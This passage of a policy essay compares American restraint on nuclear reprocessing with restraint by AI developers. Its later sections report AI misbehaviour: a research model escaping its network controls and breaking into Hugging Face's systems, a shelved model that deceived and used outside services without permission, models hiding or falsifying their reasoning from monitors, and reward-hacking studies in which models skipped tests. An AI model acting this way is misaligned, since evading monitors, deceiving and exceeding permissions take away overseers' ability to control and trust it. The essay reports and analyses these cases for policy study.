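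By February 1977 Iran's chief negotiator, Ahmad Etemad, was prepared to give up national reprocessing altogether. Cleary connects this change to Carter, who had campaigned on tougher terms for nuclear exports. The change came two months before the deferral, but Ford's October 1976 announcement of a delay could have contributed to it. In August 1978 negotiators initialled an agreement that ruled out reprocessing American-supplied fuel in Iran, but the revolution came before anyone signed it.

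Cleary found that American efforts to stop these plants had mixed results. They worked best when a country's leaders thought their relationship with Washington was vital and believed that a fuel plant would endanger it, as South Korea's leaders did and Pakistan's did not. When the efforts failed, it was often because the United States wanted something else more, such as West German cooperation in Europe or Pakistani help against the Soviet Union. Stopping a supplier usually caused delay, but it did not change the mind of a government determined to have the technology, and both Pakistan and Brazil found another way to get it.

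Four cases are too few to support a general rule. Cleary also chose only countries that the United States had tried to influence, so he cannot show how many would have dropped their plants anyway. Brazil might well have done so, given the programme's cost. He does not treat the end of American commercial reprocessing as a cause in any of the four cases, and his explanations do not depend on it.

### South Korea asks again

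South Korea has long wanted permission to reprocess. Under the nuclear agreement in force until 2015, it needed American consent to reprocess any fuel that the United States had enriched or that had been used in a reactor of American design. This requirement covered all but two of its light-water reactors.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, a state laboratory, leads the campaign for reprocessing in South Korea. It favours pyroprocessing, in which operators dissolve spent fuel in molten salt and extract the plutonium mixed with other elements. The institute says the mixture is hard to use in a bomb. Six American national laboratories studied the claim and reported in 2009 that pyroprocessing and two similar methods offered "only a modest improvement" over ordinary reprocessing, mainly against terrorists, since a government could still purify the plutonium.

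The institute also argues that South Korea is running out of room for spent fuel. The country's storage pools are filling up, and the institute calculates that burying the spent fuel expected by 2100 would take a site of 80 square kilometres, larger than Manhattan. The International Panel on Fissile Materials replies that this figure includes a surrounding zone where people could live and work, as long as nobody drilled deep. One South Korean power station already stores thousands of tonnes of spent fuel in dry containers, and the others could do the same. The state utility that would have to pay for pyroprocessing has not embraced it.

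The campaign has drawn much of its political force from Japan's exemption. Many South Koreans resented that Reagan had given Japan advance consent to reprocess and that Barack Obama would not give them the same. American officials answered that South Korea had agreed with North Korea in 1992 to keep enrichment and reprocessing off the peninsula. This persuaded few people in Seoul, because the North had flagrantly broken that agreement. The new US-South Korean agreement of 2015 did not include advance consent but left room to add it later.

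President Trump went further than Obama had when he met President Lee Jae Myung in South Korea in October 2025. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), which the two governments published in November, says the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the existing nuclear agreement and subject to American law. This promises support but does not give consent. The next line is much firmer, stating that the United States "has given approval" for South Korea to build nuclear-powered submarines.

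The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* warned that the plants would let South Korea make bomb material while its politicians were openly debating whether to have nuclear weapons. Wi Sung-lac, the national security adviser, said the purpose was purely economic, according to Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025). The United States could no longer cite its own restraint in reply, because Trump had ordered his government that May to look into reprocessing at home.

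Formal talks on carrying out the agreement opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). They soon became linked to the $350 billion that South Korea had promised, in the same deal, to invest in the United States. By September the two sides were arguing about whether new reactors should follow an American or a Korean design, and about South Korea's part in a pyroprocessing project. American negotiators wanted to tie that project to the Korean investment (김, 2026, *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나*).

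In November, South Korea's presidential security office acknowledged that the investment delays were holding up the security talks, which had effectively stalled after the June meeting. In *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, Ji (2026) expected the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to make the deal even harder to carry out. South Korea still had no reprocessing plant and no American consent to operate one.

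## What the nuclear cases have in common, and whether the American example changed anything

In April 1977 Britain, France and West Germany already had civilian reprocessing plants, and Japan had one ready to start. Brazil and Pakistan each had a contract to buy a plant. South Korea and Taiwan had recently given up trying to get one.

| Country | Plant or contract in April 1977 | Energy dependence | Market gained from American withdrawal | American leverage used | Outcome | Why reprocessing ended or never began |
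|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Older plant running; THORP planned | Moderate: own coal and North Sea oil, no uranium | Japanese and European contracts | Almost none | THORP ran 1994–2018; last plant closed in 2022 | Customers did not renew |
| France | UP2 running; UP3 planned | High: little oil or coal | Japanese and German contracts | Almost none | Still reprocesses | Has not ended |
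| Japan | Tokai finished; contracts in Europe | High: three-quarters of its energy from the Middle East | None; it was a customer | Consent rights, used to delay | Tokai ran; Rokkasho is unfinished | Has not ended as a policy |
| West Germany | Pilot plant running; site offered at Gorleben | Moderate: own coal, little oil | None | Pressure, mainly over Brazil | Gave up both large plants; pilot plant closed in 1990 | Protest, cost and cheaper offers from abroad |
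| Brazil | Contract with West Germany | High for oil, but large rivers for hydropower | None | Pressure on Bonn; talk of fuel guarantees | Never built the plant | Cost, and less demand than expected |
| Pakistan | Contract with France | High for oil, but only one power reactor | None | Aid cut off; pressure on Paris | No commercial plant | France withdrew |
| South Korea | None; cancelled a French plant in 1975 | High: imported all its oil | None | Threats to the alliance and to reactor supplies | No plant | American pressure |
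| Taiwan | None; gave up by October 1976 | High: imported nearly all its oil | None | Quiet pressure | No plant | American pressure |

None of the four countries that already had a reprocessing plant stopped because Carter asked, but the four that still had to acquire one all ended up without a commercial plant. Pakistan is a weak example of success, however, because it now makes plutonium for weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

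The outcomes alone cannot show whether American restraint at home had any influence. The policy seems to have failed with countries that already had reprocessing plants and worked with those that did not, but the countries without plants also faced far more pressure from Washington and were much further from being able to reprocess anything.

### Reprocessing and plutonium worldwide

Ten countries have operated a civilian reprocessing plant. Von Hippel and Takubo (2022), in *Banning Plutonium Separation*, count five that are still committed to reprocessing: China, France, India, Japan and Russia. Belgium, Italy, Germany, the United States and Britain have stopped. Japan's large plant is not yet running, so only four countries have a substantial programme in operation.

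If "commercial" means reprocessing for paying customers, the number is smaller still. France and Russia have sold the service to other countries. Russia has a 400-tonne-a-year plant at Ozersk and a newer 250-tonne plant in Siberia. India's three 100-tonne plants mainly serve its breeder programme. China had a 50-tonne pilot plant and was building two 200-tonne plants when von Hippel and Takubo wrote. Every country that still reprocesses, except Japan, first did so to make bombs.

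The stock of plutonium has grown even as the number of countries has fallen. Governments declared about 379 tonnes of civil plutonium at the end of 2024, 5 tonnes more than a year earlier, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). This total includes 49.4 tonnes of American plutonium, which the panel believes is mostly still in weapon components, and it leaves out India. Correcting for both gives about 340 tonnes:

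| Where the plutonium is | Tonnes at the end of 2024 | Foreign-owned part |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 140.9 | 24.1 |
| France | 113.7 | 14.5 |
| Russia | 66.1 | – |
| India | about 10 (estimate) | – |
| Japan | 8.6 | – |
| China | 0.04 (last report, for 2016) | – |
| **Total** | **about 340** | |

The world's civil plutonium stock is enough for more than 42,000 bombs at 8 kg each. Von Hippel and Takubo put the stock at about 100 tonnes when the Cold War ended, so it has more than tripled since then. Britain and France hold three-quarters of it. Carter's directive aimed to minimise the world's accumulation of such material, and by that standard the policy failed.

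Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, including 35.8 tonnes held in Britain and France. A year later the total was unchanged, although 1.3 tonnes had moved from France to Japan as reactor fuel, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum.

### Why the allies refused

#### Energy need

Carter accepted that the allies needed energy more than the United States did. That need explains much of why France and Japan did not follow the American deferral in 1977, but less of why Britain did not. Britain had begun pumping North Sea oil two years earlier and could have run a first series of breeders without the THORP reprocessing plant.

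South Korea and Taiwan depended on imported oil as heavily as Japan did, and they gave up reprocessing anyway. Italy's prime minister told Washington in 1977 that his country needed energy autonomy, but its last reprocessing plant closed in 1983. Several governments that had reason to want plutonium because they were short of energy still managed without it.

Even a government that was sure it wanted breeders could have waited to reprocess. The Soviet Union ran its first two prototype breeders on enriched uranium. Von Hippel and Takubo argue that if other countries had done the same, they could have tested breeders without the expense of reprocessing or a plutonium surplus. A large breeder fleet, which no country ever built, would still have needed plutonium eventually.

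The need for reprocessing has also weakened since 1977. Adjusted for inflation, the price of uranium has fluctuated around an average of about $100 a kilogram, with no lasting rise. Von Hippel and Takubo cite an official international estimate that known deposits would last more than 135 years at the 2019 rate of use. France and Japan kept reprocessing anyway, so something other than need must help explain why.

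#### Sunk investment

A government that already has a plant can reprocess for much less than one that has to build one, and it has workers and contracts to consider. France and Japan were in this position. But THORP was still only a plan when the British Parliament voted for it. The United States gave up Barnwell when it was nearly complete, and the West German utilities abandoned Wackersdorf during construction. Private companies owned Barnwell and Wackersdorf, and neither government rescued them.

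Past spending explains why countries continued reprocessing better than it explains why they refused Carter. Even then, it mattered most where the government made somebody pay for reprocessing to continue. The French utility EDF bought Britain's AGR power stations in 2009. EDF kept reprocessing its fuel in France, where the government requires it to support reprocessing. It had no such duty in Britain and, with the same knowledge of the costs, declined to renew its contracts with the THORP reprocessing plant, which closed after finishing its remaining work.

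Von Hippel and Takubo conclude that reprocessing continues only where governments require it. They say governments still do so because of links to weapons programmes, jobs and tax revenue near the plants, and a belief that reprocessing makes nuclear waste safer. They want a worldwide ban, so they have an interest in finding no good reason for reprocessing. But EDF's behaviour in Britain would be hard to explain if reprocessing paid for itself.

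#### Commercial opportunity

British and French companies gained customers who might otherwise have been able to choose an American supplier, which helps explain why they built THORP and UP3. The hope of export orders also explains why West Germany would not cancel its contract with Brazil. It does not explain why Japan, which was paying for the European plants, or Pakistan, which wanted a bomb, did not follow the American example.

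The gain is easy to exaggerate. Barnwell's owners had planned to serve American power stations, so the United States gave up little foreign business. BNFL had announced THORP in 1974, when it still expected American competition. France also turned down business in Pakistan when it thought the buyer was dangerous.

#### Doubt about American motives and constancy

Many governments complained about American motives, but it is hard to find one whose decision depended on them. British officials supported Carter's proposed evaluation and wanted his fuel guarantees, but Britain still approved THORP. Distrust probably hurt the American fuel offers more than it affected these decisions.

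The doubts that US policy would last were reasonable. Reagan reversed Carter's policy in 1981, and Clinton turned US policy against plutonium fuel again in 1993. George W. Bush's Global Nuclear Energy Partnership would have had Japan and the states with nuclear weapons reprocess fuel for everyone else, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Plutonium Nonproliferation and Radioactive Waste Politics in East Asia* (2010). In May 2025 Trump made "recycling, reprocessing" part of official nuclear policy (Federal Register, 2025). In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy asked companies for plans to build and run reprocessing plants.

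American practice has been much steadier than American policy. No commercial reprocessing plant has operated in the United States since 1972, regardless of the president's position. In April 2026 a federal nuclear regulator told members of Congress that policy did not prohibit reprocessing and that investing in it was a commercial decision, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). A foreign government that relied on presidential statements would have had to change its view of American reprocessing several times during the half century in which American utilities kept storing their spent fuel.

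### Separating the example from pressure, offers and cost

Carter used several methods at once, but some countries faced only one of them. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their plants under American pressure before the United States had shown any restraint of its own, so pressure could work without an American example. It did not always work, since Pakistan refused Ford's demands in 1976.

Britain and France come closest to testing whether the American example could work without pressure. Carter deferred commercial reprocessing at home, said publicly that he would not impose his will on them, and left their plants alone, but both countries went ahead with reprocessing. He could not have threatened France very effectively in any case, because from 1970 the Soviet Union had offered enriched uranium to other countries, France above all, with "no strings attached", as Martinez writes. A paper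 for the 1980 policy review, now in the National Security Archive, includes the admission that "we no longer have the nuclear supply leverage to impose our will on others."

With Japan, the United States had a legal veto as well as its own example, and the result was delay. Japan made concessions at Tokai because of the veto. The French and British governments saw the same example and made no comparable concession over their own plants.

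The offers of guaranteed fuel were never fairly tested, because Carter's officials were still discussing how to provide the guarantees in 1980. Iran was the most promising case until its revolution.

Cost stopped reprocessing plants independently of US policy. It permanently ended commercial reprocessing in the United States after Reagan had lifted the deferral, and it helped to end the West German and British programmes. Kuperman found the same trend in plutonium fuel (MOX). Seven countries entered the commercial MOX business even though the United States had discouraged reprocessing since 1976, and by 2018 five of them had stopped or decided to stop. The main causes were high costs and public opposition, both of which he traces largely to the dangers of handling plutonium.

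Pressure and cost have each succeeded in cases where the American example played no part. The example did not succeed alone in any of the cases, though it may have helped in combination with something else.

### Three claims about the example

#### It had no effect

This is close to the truth for the industrial allies. By 1980, three years after Carter had hoped that others would follow, even the policy's strongest supporters were not relying on the example. In June of that year Speth (1980), who chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, urged the secretary of state in *Implementation of the President's Non-Proliferation Policy* to carry out the 1977 policy in full. A paper in the National Security Archive summarises the council's view that the European and Japanese programmes were already in trouble, and that by keeping up the pressure the United States "could assist their demise". The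 paper's counterargument was that the allies believed they had the right to make these judgments for themselves. Both sides were arguing about how hard the United States should press the allies.

The claim is harder to test for countries without reprocessing plants. Of the ten countries on von Hippel and Takubo's list, only China opened its first civilian reprocessing plant after 1977, and it already had nuclear weapons. No country without them has joined the list since Japan. If American companies had been reprocessing at Barnwell throughout the 1980s, more governments might have asked for their own plants, as the State Department had feared in 1976.

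But cheap uranium, failed breeder reactors and the suppliers' refusal to export plants would probably have produced much the same list. Governments that never asked for a plant left few documents explaining why. So the American example may have had a small effect, but there is no good evidence that it had a large one.

#### It made pressure on countries without plants more credible

Ford's advisers had already argued that restraint at home would make the American position less hypocritical. The best evidence that they were right is France's withdrawal from the Pakistani contract in May 1978, a year after the deferral. Iran's draft agreement that August is also consistent with their argument.

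Each case has a better explanation than Carter's example, however. France had growing reason to think that Pakistan wanted a bomb, and Iran's chief negotiator had become willing to give up national reprocessing before Carter announced the deferral. Much of the pressure to block reprocessing exports also began under Ford, which leaves less for Carter's example to explain. Von Hippel and Takubo give the Ford administration too much credit when they say it blocked exports to Brazil, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, because the French withdrew from Pakistan under Carter and West Germany never cancelled its Brazilian contract.

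The documents on these cases do not record any foreign official dropping an objection because the Americans had given up reprocessing too. Such a record would be stronger evidence that the American example mattered. South Korea's later complaint suggests that the effect on buyers was limited. American companies did not reprocess for decades, but South Koreans still felt unfairly treated because Japan was allowed to.

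The deferral may have mattered more to the sellers, because they could no longer accuse Washington of protecting an American rival. This is the most likely way the example helped, although France and West Germany had other reasons to limit their exports.

#### It strengthened critics in other countries

Frontline reports that American pressure "encouraged opposition parties and activist groups" in countries where nuclear energy was a political issue, but it gives no examples. Britain is the clearest example, since opponents of THORP relied on the American decision at the Windscale Inquiry and in Parliament.

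They lost anyway, and so did the Japanese government researchers who doubted the need for a second plant. Critics in West Germany did win at Gorleben, but because of the danger of an accident and local opposition.

Later opposition to plutonium fuel also had local causes. Kuperman counts four countries that halted some or all of their MOX activities while still allowing nuclear power: Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. In Germany, the decisive event was a 1991 accident that contaminated a worker at the Hanau fuel factory. Public outrage forced the factory to close permanently.

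This claim is the best supported of the three, but only in the sense that the American example gave critics something to cite. There is little sign that the example changed any decision.

### A model of the follower's choice

The following model is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented. It assumes that a follower compares what it would gain by copying the leader's restraint with what it would give up:

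**The follower copies the restraint if P + C > B + M**

- P is persuasion, or how much the leader's example and reasons matter to the follower.
- C is the cost of the penalties that the follower expects if it goes ahead, including any fuel or aid it would lose.
- B is the follower's own benefit from reprocessing.
- M is the value of the market that the leader has vacated.

| | Supplier such as Britain | Dependent state such as South Korea |
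|---|---|---|
| P, persuasion | 10 | 5 |
| C, penalties | 5 | 60 |
| B, own benefit | 40 | 30 |
| M, vacated market | 30 | 0 |
| P + C | 15 | 65 |
| B + M | 70 | 30 |
| Choice | Reprocesses | Gives up reprocessing |

Suppose the leader keeps reprocessing. It then sets no example and vacates no market, so P and M are both zero. Britain compares 5 with 40 and still reprocesses, while South Korea compares 60 with 30 and still gives up reprocessing. With these numbers, the leader's restraint changes neither decision.

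American restraint changes how much pressure the leader would need to apply. Without it, penalties above 40 would stop Britain. With it, they would have to exceed 60, because the vacated market adds 30 to Britain's gain from continuing and the American example subtracts only 10. For South Korea, restraint lowers the necessary penalty from 30 to 25. Restraint makes a follower easier to stop only if the example reduces its gain from continuing by more than the vacated market adds. If France had withdrawn as well, the vacated market would have been worth even more to Britain, and the last remaining supplier would have had the strongest reason to continue.

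The example could also work by making threats more believable. Suppose South Korea thinks there is only a 40% chance that the United States would carry out its threat. The expected penalty is then 24, and adding 5 for persuasion gives 29, just short of the 30 needed. If American restraint raises that chance to 60%, the expected penalty becomes 36 and the total 41, so South Korea gives up. The deferral decides the outcome here, almost entirely by making the threat more believable.

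The real South Korea cancelled its plant before the deferral, so the penalties it expected must have been enough on their own to stop it. In Pakistan, where the government wanted a bomb, B was apparently higher than anything Washington threatened or offered. Britain stopped when B fell, because by 2018 THORP's foreign customers had gone and its main British customer did not want the service. That could make B negative and M zero, in which case a follower would stop even if P and C were zero.

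One weakness of the model is that it treats each country as a single decision-maker. In West Germany, the federal government, the state of Lower Saxony and the electricity companies all had different interests, and the state and the companies ended a project the federal government wanted.

The model also assumes that the leader can raise C without affecting B. In practice, a threat to cut off fuel can make a country want its own plutonium more.

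## AI developers that held back a model or a design, and what their rivals did

An AI developer can decide not to build a model, or not to train it in a way that makes it more dangerous. It can also build a model and keep it off the market, or release it later than planned. Carter's deferral was formally a delay, but the Barnwell plant never started operating, so it never separated any commercial plutonium. A model kept off the market, by contrast, already exists, so its developer can use it, a thief could copy it, and it can do damage from inside the company.

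| Case | What the developer held back | Kind of restraint | How long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The largest version of a text generator | Delay | Nearly nine months | Some copied the restraint; two graduates published a copy of the model |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, 2024) | The code and trained model | Delay | Six months | Baidu, ByteDance and an American start-up built their own |
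| Readable reasoning (several developers, 2025) | Training that teaches a model to hide its reasoning | Not building | Continuing | OpenAI adopted it for at least two models |
| Largest training run (OpenAI, 2026) | The run itself | Not building, for a time | On hold from August, with no restart date given | No known response |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | A finished model | Not releasing | A successor came out within two months | Anthropic launched new models |
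| Code of conduct (Microsoft, 2026) | Models that put finishing a task above human control | Not building, in draft | Meant to apply from 2027 | Too early to say |

### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. OpenAI published its method and a small version with 124 million parameters. It held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model.

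OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Some other developers copied this restraint. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had yet published a full-size model. The Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, had explicitly adopted a similar staged release. The Allen Institute had worked with the University of Washington on a fake-news generator meant to help detect fake news.

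Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had made a copy and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In an essay called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that his copy would probably do little harm, but that publishing it would punish a developer for being careful. It would also make it harder to establish safety norms before someone built a truly dangerous model. (His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, so he gave up less than he had first thought.)

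Leahy's case is better evidence that a leader's example can influence others than anything in the nuclear cases, because he gave OpenAI's caution as his reason and OpenAI had no aid or fuel to withhold from him.

The restraint lasted until 22 August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Wired*, they had used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. They argued that a model so cheap to copy was not worth keeping secret. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in full the next month.

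OpenAI's example persuaded several groups to hold back their models, but this could keep such a model from the public only if every group that could build one did the same. Once Gokaslan and Cohen had posted their model, anyone could download it. By contrast, France's decision to reprocess did not give South Korea a plant.

Leahy's restraint did not last either. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built downloadable alternatives to GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 through its own servers, so outsiders could no longer easily tell whether it was withholding the model for safety or for money. The French had the same difficulty judging American motives in 1977.

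### GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got around the controls that were supposed to keep it off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones and looked for more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

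The company said it also slowed down because its next model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if the company never intends to release it.

OpenAI said the slowdown brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. It did not say when the largest run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

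OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release. But on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

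Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than OpenAI would accept and went beyond what people had asked it to do. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to hide what it had or had not done during a task and used outside services without asking permission. OpenAI could have announced the model at its developer conference the next day.

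OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in training found a fault in the network settings on 20 September and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards.

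GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said it would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions, so the new model probably came from further training of the same base. GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, but for customers the decision meant a delay of less than two months. The decision was closer to Ford's policy of October 1976, which was to wait until someone had shown that the danger was manageable, than to Carter's indefinite deferral.

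The older GPT-6 Astra also stayed on sale, although it had safety problems of its own. On the day OpenAI shelved the model's successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had invented false identities to deceive software developers.

#### How competitors responded

The day after the decision, Jackson predicted that rivals would take advantage of it. Some of OpenAI's users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, its closest competitor, and the companies further behind (Google, SpaceXAI and Meta) had "huge incentives" to hurry.

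Anthropic introduced two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model clearly did not stop Anthropic from releasing its own. But a large model takes months to train and test, so Anthropic must have started on these well before 28 September, and the launch is weak evidence that it was exploiting OpenAI's decision.

Anthropic also held back, delaying the early training of a recent model to improve security, according to a spokesperson cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an investigation for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). Mills gives no date for the delay. The spokesperson did not attribute it to OpenAI's example, and Anthropic's own security problems were enough to explain it.

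OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Carter attached no such condition to the deferral. The clause is a sensible precaution for a company that could lose its customers within weeks, but competitors can infer from it that OpenAI may relax its requirements if they release systems with weaker safeguards.

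On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, used its *People must remain in control of the future* to propose shared limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. They presumably do not expect their own example to be enough.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, according to Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer think anyone can safely release the strongest models. Some want to use future models only internally, and others want to stop training new ones.

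The companies are using these models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

Before OpenAI releases a model to the public, employees try it on their real work, a standard stage of the process the company set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. At this stage the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI calls this move out of isolation a large change in risk, and it monitors everything the model does then. If the evidence of safety falls short, the company may stop training or cancel the release.

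OpenAI has sometimes restricted internal use as well. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended employees' access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring.

Keeping a model off the market does little to reduce some of the worst dangers. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face intrusion, so a stricter release policy would not have prevented the intrusion. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

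Withholding a model from customers while using it for research may also do little to slow competitors. A rival that sees OpenAI do this has no reason to slow its own research, and may conclude that it is falling behind. Similarly, the United States went on separating plutonium for weapons after it deferred commercial reprocessing in 1977, and foreign officials could call that hypocrisy.

### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

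Microsoft has proposed restraint at an earlier stage, in the design of its models. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft would require Microsoft's models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) in the trade publication THE Journal.

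GPT-6.1 Astra shows what a developer would give up by adopting such a rule. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at long tasks without human help, then found that it went beyond its instructions to complete them. A model that stops when continuing would break a rule will sometimes return unfinished work where a competitor's model returns a result. Customers who care mainly about results may prefer the competitor, at least until something goes wrong.

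This is the closest AI counterpart to the deferral, since Microsoft would be forgoing a kind of model that it could build. But the code is still a plan: Microsoft had not used the draft to train anything when it was published, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own models, not the OpenAI models that the company also sells access to. Competitors cannot yet compare their products with one built under the code, and have no figures on how much the rules reduce performance.

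### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, and catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. In 2025 researchers proposed that developers avoid training methods that make the text less informative.

An OpenAI experiment that March, reported by Bowen Baker and colleagues in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, showed the danger. The researchers trained a model to write code that had to pass automatic tests. It learned to cheat, for instance by making the program skip the tests, and often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to. A monitoring model that read this reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it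 kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention.

They recommended that developers not apply this kind of penalty, even though it seems to improve behaviour at first. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues extended this advice. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They also warned about designs that reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Meta researchers had described one such design, Coconut, in December 2024.

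Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, both in London, so this proposal for restraint began partly outside the United States. Their co-authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, though researchers can sign a paper without committing their employers to anything.

OpenAI is the clearest adopter. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models and said in their documentation that it had put no direct pressure on their written reasoning during training, citing its own experiment and the joint paper as reasons. By November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, it was checking during training and before release how easy its models were to monitor. These checks are a weaker commitment than ruling out a training method, because a company can find that a model has become harder to monitor and accept that.

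OpenAI probably adopted this restraint easily because it had found the evidence itself. The developer that holds back is also the first to benefit, because it can see what its own model is planning. Britain, by contrast, would have borne the cost of stopping reprocessing while other countries got much of the benefit.

Never penalising a model's written reasoning directly may not be enough to keep it complete and accurate. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. The developer still rewards the final result, and a model may learn from that alone to write less or to write something misleading. Competitors would then have less reason to copy the practice.

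### Restraint outside the United States, and Chinese developers

In May 2024 Google DeepMind, which is based in London, published a paper in *Nature* about AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with drug molecules. It withheld the code and the trained model, and offered only limited use through a website. It did this mainly for commercial reasons, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs wanted to use AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. DeepMind had also consulted experts on biological risks. After more than a thousand scientists signed a protest letter, it promised to release the code within six months, and did so that November for non-commercial use.

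*Nature* reported in November 2024 that two Chinese companies, Baidu and ByteDance, had already produced models based on the published description, as had Chai Discovery, a start-up in San Francisco. The case shows that Chinese developers could reproduce a leading British model within months once they had a detailed account of how it worked. It does not show how they would respond to a sincere warning about danger, because the motive for holding the model back was largely commercial.

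Another Chinese company, DeepSeek, accepted slightly lower performance to keep its R1 model's reasoning readable. During training, the written reasoning often switched between languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. It reported the small loss in performance in January 2025. DeepSeek did this to help readers, and half a year before the joint paper, so it was not following anyone's safety example. The reward also applied directly to the written reasoning, a practice OpenAI later said it had avoided.

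No Chinese developer is publicly known to have postponed a model because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. One may have done so privately, but Chinese companies have a commercial reason to continue, since American firms are already adopting their open-weight models.

AI developers have followed each other in making written promises of restraint more than in acting on them. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that set conditions for pausing development, and OpenAI wrote most of its own that December. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of Beijing, signed commitments that the British and South Korean governments had organised for a summit in Seoul. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of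 Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among their shared features.

The companies probably imitated one another, since their policies use similar concepts and each could read the others'. But METR had promoted the idea from the beginning, and two governments had asked the companies to sign. The companies also gave up little by making the promises, because each chooses its own thresholds and may never have to act on them.

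### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report.

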